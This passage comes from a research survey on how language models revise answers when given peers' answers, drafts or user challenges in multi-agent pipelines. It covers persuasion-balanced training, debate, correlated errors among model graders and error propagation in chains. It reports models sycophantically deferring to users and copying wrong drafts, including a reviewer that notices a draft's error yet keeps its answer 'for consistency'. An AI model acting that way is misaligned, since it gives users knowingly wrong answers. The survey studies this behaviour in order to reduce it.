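When Hao and colleagues counted only wrong receivers with at least one correct peer, helpful revision was ahead by 8 to 9 points. The restriction matters because, among wrong receivers that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% had a correct majority among their peers. One correct peer is seldom enough. When they controlled the answers of four peers, the receivers' accuracy was 6% with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

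Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) provide another comparison in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, from trivia discussions in which another model argues for a different answer. The table shows the results of the studies that gave models comparable chances to be misled and corrected.

| Study | Receivers | Suppliers | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
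|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Four models, 7–9B | Six bare answers | 63 | 52 |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One argued answer | 75 | 66 |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One argued answer | 73 | 59 |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | One argued answer | 45 | 62 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 23 models, 14–70B | Four bare answers | 25 | 59 |
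| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 23 models, 14–70B | Four bare answers | 59 | 70 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 23 models, 14–70B | Four bare answers | 80 | 95 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four bare answers | 24 | 33 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four answers with reasoning | 32 | 40 |

Qu and colleagues suggest that the peers in their study corrected few mistakes because they gave no reasons. That may have lowered the correction rate, but it cannot explain why the studies disagree about whether helpful or harmful revision is more common. Helpful revision is also more common in Hussain and Nielbo's study, where the peers gave only answers, and in Hao and colleagues' study, both with and without reasoning.

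The receiver's strength fits the results in the table better. The small models lost right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, while the larger models did the reverse. Stronger models may be better at identifying which of their answers are doubtful, and so mostly change those. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, including whether the receiver could see its first answer.

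Even a receiver that is easier to correct than to mislead can lose accuracy, because it may have few mistakes to correct. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *k* its harmful revision rate and *c* its helpful revision rate, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Lee points out that a challenge from the user raises a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. On a set of science questions, OLMo-2-7B corrected 37% of its wrong answers after the user's challenge and abandoned 13% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy was 74%. It started at 77% and lost about one point, although a loss that small could be chance.

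### When reasoning first helps

A receiver can gain new evidence by reasoning through a question itself and comparing its result with the suppliers' answer. How useful that evidence is depends on whether the receiver can work out the answer. The question 4 × 28 + 15 contains everything needed to answer it, but a model that never learned when the Suez Canal opened cannot produce the date by reasoning.

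Suppose a question has four options and mistakes fall evenly among the wrong ones. If a model's own derivation is right 90% of the time, it should count for 3.3 logits in favor of its answer over each alternative. If it is right only 37% of the time, the average accuracy of Hussain and Nielbo's models on GPQA, it should count for 0.6 logits, and even a moderately reliable supplier's answer should outweigh it.

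Hussain and Nielbo's results follow this pattern. They divided the MMLU subjects into 20 subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mainly require recall, such as history and law. Reasoning First raised both scores on the first group but neither on the second. They chose this division after noticing the pattern, but a rater who knew only their written criterion agreed with it on 56 of the 57 subjects. The gain in receptivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

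The next table shows the effects of reasoning in three studies, in percentage points. For Lee's models, the table compares replies of up to 1,024 tokens with replies of up to 96. The user in that study never gave an answer, so the last column shows the change in how many wrong answers those models corrected by themselves.

| Study | First answer | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU, can be worked out | Immediate | +7.2 | +9.6 |
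| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU, recall | Immediate | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | Immediate | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | Immediate | +5.9 | −7.3 |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Immediate | −5.2 | +30.9 |
| Lee, Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Immediate | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Qu and colleagues | After reasoning | +27.4 | −20.2 |

Some of the gains may have nothing to do with how the models treated suppliers. In both Lee's study and Hussain and Nielbo's, the models first answered immediately and could reason only when they answered again. They might have corrected many of the same mistakes by reasoning the second time, even with no peers or challenge. Neither study included that control, so the gains are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model a better judge of advice.

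Qu and colleagues' models reasoned before each of their two answers, and their first argument stayed in the context. This helped them defend right answers against six wrong peers, but also wrong answers against right peers. When all six peers were right, the share of initially wrong models that kept their wrong answer rose from 27% to 50%. Reasoning had probably also fixed some of the easier mistakes in the first round, leaving harder ones for the peers to correct.

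Reasoning still gave these models a better trade-off than Reflection gave Hussain and Nielbo's models. If both kinds of disagreement were equally common, reasoning would save 27 right answers for every 20 corrections it prevented, raising overall accuracy.

Soffer and colleagues also repeated their experiment with reasoning, but because the group was unanimously wrong, the experiment could measure only resistance to wrong answers. Batra and colleagues found that debaters often settle on a new answer before they write anything. This is another reason for caution, because reasoning that starts after the decision may only justify it.

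On tasks where a model can complete the derivation, Hussain and Nielbo recommend having it work out its answer before it sees its peers' answers, so that those answers don't steer the derivation. Qu and colleagues' results show the drawback of this approach when the derivation is wrong, since the model then has an argument for its mistake. The advice is therefore better suited to arithmetic and code that the model can run than to science questions it usually gets wrong.

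### Training for both

Training can teach a model to make better use of what it already knows. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers it led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Their *persuasion-balanced training* uses equal numbers of examples of rejecting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia discussions.

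| Training | Resistance (%) | Receptivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Balanced training raised both resistance and receptivity. Training only to resist raised Mistral-7B's resistance from 25% to 65% but lowered its receptivity from 66% to 22%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it lowered both scores, perhaps because some trained versions refused to answer questions.

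The balanced models seem to have learned a sensible rule: switch based on how probable each answer is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own probabilities for the two answers were enough to predict whether it would switch about 96% of the time, and how confident either side sounded made no significant difference. Balanced training also helped beyond trivia, on commonsense questions. There, the accuracy of a pair of models varied by 5.3 points depending on which spoke first, but by 0.8 points when the larger model had received balanced training.

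Other training methods had mixed results. Song and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers written for prompts that included peers' answers. Resistance fell by 16 points, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 7. Reinforcement learning kept the gain in corrections and kept resistance within a point of its original level.

But rewarding a model for right answers can teach it to depend on other models. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models alongside two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Qwen2.5-3B solved 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems when it saw the reasoning of two such peers. When both peers were wrong, it solved 48.7%, compared with 64.9% after training without peers. When the peers gave only their answers, its accuracy fell from 73.0% with one peer right to 5.4% with both wrong. One of the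 two answers had always been right during training, so the model had little incentive to produce a third.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to teach models to rely on a peer's track record. A model reads the peers' past answers and names the most reliable peer before it sees the new question and the peers' responses. Rewarding the model both for naming the right peer and for its final answer raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 100% on the mathematics problems when it could see the peers' reasoning. That result depends on one peer being infallible. When the researchers had the reliable peer give a wrong answer, models using this procedure often accepted that answer, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%.

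*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training on questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. Its measures of success include how often the model picks the answer a user suggests and how accurate it is when the user suggests nothing. A model that learned to ignore every suggestion could do well on both, so neither would show that it had become less receptive to corrections.

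### Stronger models

Zhou and colleagues tested the track-record procedure on stronger models without training them. In one test, one peer argued for the right answer to each exam question and three others argued for wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored 84% alone and 82% after reading the peers' arguments with no record of their past answers, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% both times. Each model may have made helpful and harmful revisions that cancelled out. When the models first had to identify the most reliable peer from its record, their scores rose to 88% and 99%. The test had only 90 questions, so GPT-5.2 answered about three more correctly than it did alone.

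Shapira and colleagues tested for the trade-off in GPT-5.6 and Claude models, using suggestions that were right half the time. A receiver that perfectly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones would have adopted exactly half. Claude Opus 5 adopted far fewer, even from sources described as trustworthy, so it must have rejected many right suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted far more than half, so it must have accepted many wrong ones. However, these averages do not measure how often either model resisted wrong suggestions or accepted right ones.

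Shapira and colleagues also told the models not to defer to users. The instructions mentioned only users, but they made the models less likely to adopt answers from trustworthy sources too. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in deference to users (0.87). In smaller open-weight models, removing a tiny set of parameters that supported deference to users also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

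## What flawed rationales do to a pipeline's final answer

In a pipeline, each model works from what an earlier one wrote. A message's net effect on accuracy is the number of helpful revisions it causes minus the number of harmful ones.

Suppose the supplier is right with probability *r*, the receiver is right with probability *a* on its own, and they make their mistakes independently. Then

net gain = *r*(1 − *a*) × receptivity − (1 − *r*)*a* × (1 − resistance)

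If a receiver has 60% receptivity and 70% resistance and is right half the time, it becomes more accurate with any supplier that is right more than a third of the time. If the same receiver is right 90% of the time, the supplier has to be right more than 82% of the time to improve its accuracy.

### Wrong drafts and capable reviewers

Gong and colleagues measured both sides of this account in a draft-and-review handoff, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and five models reviewed them. The tasks were database queries (BIRD), reading comprehension (DROP) and questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA). In the main comparison, the reviewer always had the passages or database description it needed, and only the draft changed. The researchers also had each reviewer answer every question three times without a draft, and counted a question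 as solvable for that reviewer if at least two of its answers were correct.

Reviewers could solve the question alone in 2,667 reviewer-question pairs. They lost 297 of these right answers (11.1%) when they saw the draft. Kimi-K2.6 did worst on database queries, losing 24 of 75 (32%). About 90% of the losses followed a wrong draft. In an audit of 82 losses, the reviewer had copied the draft's specific error in 77, so the drafts were not just causing random mistakes.

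The 11% figure understates how persuasive a wrong draft is, because it includes the questions on which the draft was right. GPT-4o-mini could write 58 of the database queries correctly alone, but it got 12 of them wrong when given a draft. Eleven of those errors came from the 17 queries for which the draft was wrong.

The next table shows how the gains and losses add up in six of the 25 combinations of reviewer and question set.

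| Reviewer | Questions | Drafts right (%) | Right alone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2WikiMultihopQA | 87 | 67 of 120 | 1 | 29 | +23 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2WikiMultihopQA | 87 | 100 of 120 | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LBMusique | 56 | 76 of 160 | 11 | 28 | +11 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | HotpotQA | 50 | 180 of 200 | 15 | 0 | −8 |
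| GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 39 | 58 of 150 | 12 | 14 | +1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | BIRD | 39 | 75 of 150 | 24 | 6 | −12 |

The first two rows use the same drafts. They helped the weaker reviewer a great deal and slightly harmed the stronger one, which had only 20 mistakes to correct. Help and harm roughly cancelled out across all 25 combinations, with an average effect of −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3).

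Reviewers also gained almost nothing from their own evidence when they saw a draft. On HotpotQA, the relevant passages raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 33% to 73% when it saw no draft. When it saw the draft, its accuracy was 67% with or without the passages. Developers may therefore gain little from giving a reviewer its own sources if it also sees a draft.

When Gong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the reviewer models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6 still cited relevant passages in nearly every case where they followed a wrong draft. One question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is the director from the US. The passages gave Wang's birthplace as Hong Kong and Richter's as Connecticut, but the draft answer was Wang. DeepSeek wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang" but gave the same answer "for consistency".

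Wrong drafts sometimes helped the reviewer. Kimi-K2.6 wrote 87 wrong drafts on LBMusique, and these raised the reviewer's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points. Accuracy fell by 23 points on the 18 questions the reviewer could answer alone and rose by 19 points on the other 69. In most of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning and the reviewer picked it out.

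A supplier's accuracy is only a rough guide to how much its drafts help the reviewer. Qwen-Plus was right on 38% of LBMusique questions and GPT-4o-mini on 56%, but Qwen-Plus's drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 16 points, while GPT-4o-mini's own drafts raised it by only 8. A second copy of the reviewer tends to fail on the same questions, so it is less often right where the reviewer needs help.

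### What makes a reviewer follow the draft

Gong and colleagues tested whether reviewers respond to the draft's conclusion by having another model rewrite each draft to reach the opposite one. Right conclusions became wrong and vice versa, while the format and most of the cited evidence stayed the same. The table gives the reviewer's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Original draft | No draft shown | Original shown | Reversed draft shown |
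|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right | 91 | 96 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57 | 37 | 67 |
| LBMusique | Right | 68 | 90 | 51 |
| LBMusique | Wrong | 11 | 8 | 50 |

Accuracy followed the draft's conclusion in all 11 tested combinations of reviewer and question set. Still, a reviewer should not simply ignore conclusions. In the last row, the reviewer could hardly ever answer the questions alone, but it was right half the time when given a corrected draft.

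These rewrites also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On LBMusique, this made GPT-4o-mini abandon 12 of 48 right answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 abandon 13 of 51, but Kimi-K2.6 abandoned only 3 of 49. On database queries, the three reviewers together changed one answer out of 113. A false final answer is apparently much less persuasive when the reviewer has to write a working query than when it can answer with a name.

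The label on the draft made no detectable difference to how often GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly. On 64 HotpotQA questions that it could answer alone but the supplier had got wrong, it gave 17 wrong answers when the draft was labelled as coming from "a teammate", 16 when it was labelled as coming from "an unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. It gave one wrong answer without a draft, and still gave 16 when instructed to put the evidence before the draft. Professional titles and track records do sway receivers in other experiments, but unlike "teammate", those labels describe how competent the supplier is.

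Answering before they saw the draft did not protect the reviewers either. On all four question-answering sets, they still benefited from right drafts and gave way to wrong ones. This appears to conflict with the advice to have a receiver work out its answer before it sees its peers' answers, but these reviewers normally gave their first answer as a short phrase. Ni found that a model's earlier *working* protected its right answers, so the reasoning may matter more than answering first.

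### When to filter messages

If a system could identify wrong drafts, it could remove them and have the reviewer start afresh. Any real detector also flags some right drafts, and removing those does harm. Let *g* be the average gain in accuracy from removing a wrong draft, *c* the average loss from removing a right one, and *p* the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged drafts that really are wrong. Removing a flagged draft changes accuracy by

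*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average, so filtering pays only if

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

On database queries, removing a wrong draft raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.9 points, and removing a right one lowered it by 20.7. Removing the drafts that the detector flags therefore improves accuracy only if the detector's precision is above 20.7/31.6, or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was only 1.7 points and the loss was 25.4, so the precision must be above 94%.

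Gong and colleagues also tested a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used the evidence to classify the draft as right or wrong. The next table compares the detector's precision with the threshold. For LBMusique, the threshold is calculated from the averages they report.

| Questions | Drafts wrong (%) | Precision needed (%) | Detector's precision (%) | Accuracy, all drafts kept (%) | Accuracy, flagged drafts removed (%) |
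|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61 | 66 | 92 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| LBMusique | 44 | 74 | 81 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13 | 94 | 35 | 74.2 | 73.0 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, although the last two are small enough to be chance. It also shows why filtering is hardest when the supplier is accurate. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the detector caught 7 of the 16 wrong drafts. To reach 94% precision with those seven, it would have had to flag none of the 104 right drafts.

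The rule assumes that the drafts a detector flags are typical. If the detector mostly catches blatant errors that the reviewer would have rejected anyway, removing those drafts gains less than *g* and the true threshold is higher.

Instead of removing a flawed draft, a pipeline can point out its error. Telling reviewers which answer was wrong and which piece of evidence it contradicted helped more than any other change the researchers made to the message, including adding a general warning or deleting the draft's answer while keeping its reasoning. Pointing to a made-up error did not help, so the reviewers were using the specific information and not just becoming more careful. Prompts that only urge caution usually trade helpful revisions for harmful ones, whereas a correct pointer adds evidence. But the researchers used the answer key to write these pointers, and a system that could produce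 them reliably without it would already have solved most of the problem.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement among models counts for less when they tend to fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the models' successes and failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The average of *n* correlated votes varies as much as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

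independent ones. For three models, this *effective number of voters* is 3/(1 + 2ρ). A correlation of 0.5 makes three models worth 1.5 independent voters.

Batra and colleagues used this formula to follow three copies of a model through twelve rounds of debate, on questions where the copies' first answers differed. By the end, the three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the reflection control. Selecting questions with initial disagreement makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. On all questions with a known answer, the copies were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters for every model after three rounds of debate, and 1.27 to 1.62 after reflection.

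Debate raised accuracy very little. After three rounds, the majority answer was correct on 89.2% of questions for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 88.0% for a vote on the first answers. Gemma-4-E4B also gained 1.2 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's gain of half a point could be due to chance. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often under debate than under reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Hao and colleagues also found that exchanging reasoning did not change the accuracy of GPT-4o's votes.

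Most of the consensus came from the minority giving in. When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended unanimously, the final answer was the initial majority's in 73 to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama debaters unanimously settled on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when they reconsidered alone.

Debate therefore removes almost all of the disagreement that could mark a question as doubtful. After twelve rounds, Qwen's debaters agreed on 99% of all questions, while the copies that reconsidered alone agreed on 84%. A developer could send the 16% on which those copies disagreed to a stronger model or a person.

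Debate may be more useful when most of a group has been misled in the same way. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage supporting a wrong answer to one, two or all three agents in a group. They compared debate with a vote among three separate runs that had read the same passages. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions. With two or three, debate was up to 24 points better when the debating agents decided by voting.

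The gains with three misinformed agents can't have come from an agent that had not read the passage. They may have come from reconsidering over several turns, since the separate runs allowed only one answer. Becker and colleagues also found that a misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but had more influence because it disagreed with its peers more often.

### Mistakes that different models share

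Models from different developers can share errors, so using them as voters only partly keeps the votes independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

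Several studies have calculated what this does to panels of graders.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
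| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding more graders of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At the correlation in the first row, a thousand graders would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that when all nine graders agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. The questions asked how one sentence relates to another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

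In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had graders choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Errors in the reference answers could account for part of this, since accurate graders would all appear to fail on a mislabelled question. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this check for the small models, which make so many real mistakes that a few false ones have little effect.

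A panel can be accurate even when its effective number of independent voters is low. The same three leading graders reached 93.3% by majority vote, the best result of any panel on that set. The mixed panel of eleven had far more independent voters but scored 91.5%, because the added independence did not make up for its weaker members. On a second set, about safety, the leading models had a much smaller advantage, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the trio.

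Panels also vary in whether they beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, reports that its panel outperformed each individual grader. Kohli's panel matched its best grader on one set of questions and trailed it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. These comparisons somewhat favour single models, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results.

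Shared errors also appear outside exams and grading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

### Longer chains

An error can become harder to detect as it passes through several models. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline in which four language models, acting as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, produced financial reports. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's notes. In their example, a company's costs change from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the false figure, the writer explains the growth, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the internally consistent report. GPT-4o, also working without sources, flagged 72% of the altered figures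 in the researcher's notes and 51% in the final report.

Singh and Pawar then added a program that compared figures with the source data. Without it, 61% of the errors survived. When the program checked only the final report, 58% survived, and when it checked after every handoff, 16% survived. This comparison understates the value of a final check, because no later agent could correct the errors it flagged. In a separate test, a similar program still recognised 67% of the altered figures in the final report, so a final check followed by a rewrite would probably have done much better. Stronger evidence for checking early is that the check after the first handoff caught 75% of the errors, and the two later checks raised the total only to 77%.

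Errors can also last without spreading. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a wrong name inserted into a message survived three further handoffs in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the message format, but it did not corrupt the facts around it. Nothing else in the message could have revealed that the name was wrong. Errors spread more easily in code, because later work has to run on top of earlier work. *ChainSWE* (2026) had agents fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. They failed on the second or third bug 663 times, and 318 of those failures disappeared when the earlier bugs had correct fixes.

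Chaining models can also reduce unsupported content. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran chains of three models in which each saw the original request and all earlier answers. Their measure of unsupported content fell from 0.42 after the first model to 0.27 after the third. Factual accuracy meanwhile slipped from 0.79 to 0.77, so the later models may have removed or softened doubtful claims without replacing them with correct ones. Access to the original request may also have helped, since Singh and Pawar's later agents saw only what the previous one had written.

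Much of the influence on later agents in a chain seems to come from the written reasons they receive. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes agents that pass on a position, a confidence score and a reason. Removing the reason cut the drift in later agents' positions by nearly four-fifths, while removing only the numbers cut it by less than a third. The reason could still reveal the position in words, so the result does not show that the arguments themselves were responsible.

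### Which designs the evidence favours

For questions with a short, checkable answer, the evidence favours collecting separate answers first and voting on them. Debate takes more compute and, in Batra and colleagues' experiments, adds about a point at best. The system can also use the separate answers to find disputed questions and reserve further discussion or a stronger model for those.

The model that reviews a draft should preferably be different from the one that wrote it. Gong and colleagues took database queries that GPT-4o-mini's drafts had got wrong, removed the drafts, and had GPT-4o-mini answer again, which gained 10.9 points. Giving the questions to GPT-4.1-mini, which is about equally accurate on its own, gained 17.4. Across eight replacement reviewers, accuracy alone explained 77% of the variation in how much each recovered, so choosing a stronger reviewer matters more than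 choosing one from another company. Models are also less likely to copy a different model. In *Upstream Influence*, receivers repeated the previous agent's position 76% of the time when both were the same model and 53% when they were different models.

A developer can't tell from the makers' names how different two models are. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to screen candidate models without an answer key. They measured how much one model's text helped a file-compression program shorten another's, after adjusting for character frequency. Among 38 models, the pairs whose text differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as those whose text differed least. The relationship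 is too weak to predict how a particular pair will behave, but it could narrow the choice before a proper test.

Warnings are easy to add and worth trying, although the results conflict. Becker and colleagues found that one sentence telling agents that the extra passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy in votes, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Gong and colleagues found that general warnings about a draft helped much less. This may be because a false passage is easier to set aside than a draft that already contains an answer.

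Checks belong where the original evidence is still available and someone can still act on the results. The correction also has to reach the next agent in a usable form. In about a third of the cases where Singh and Pawar's program caught a false figure, the next agent left it out without supplying the correct one.
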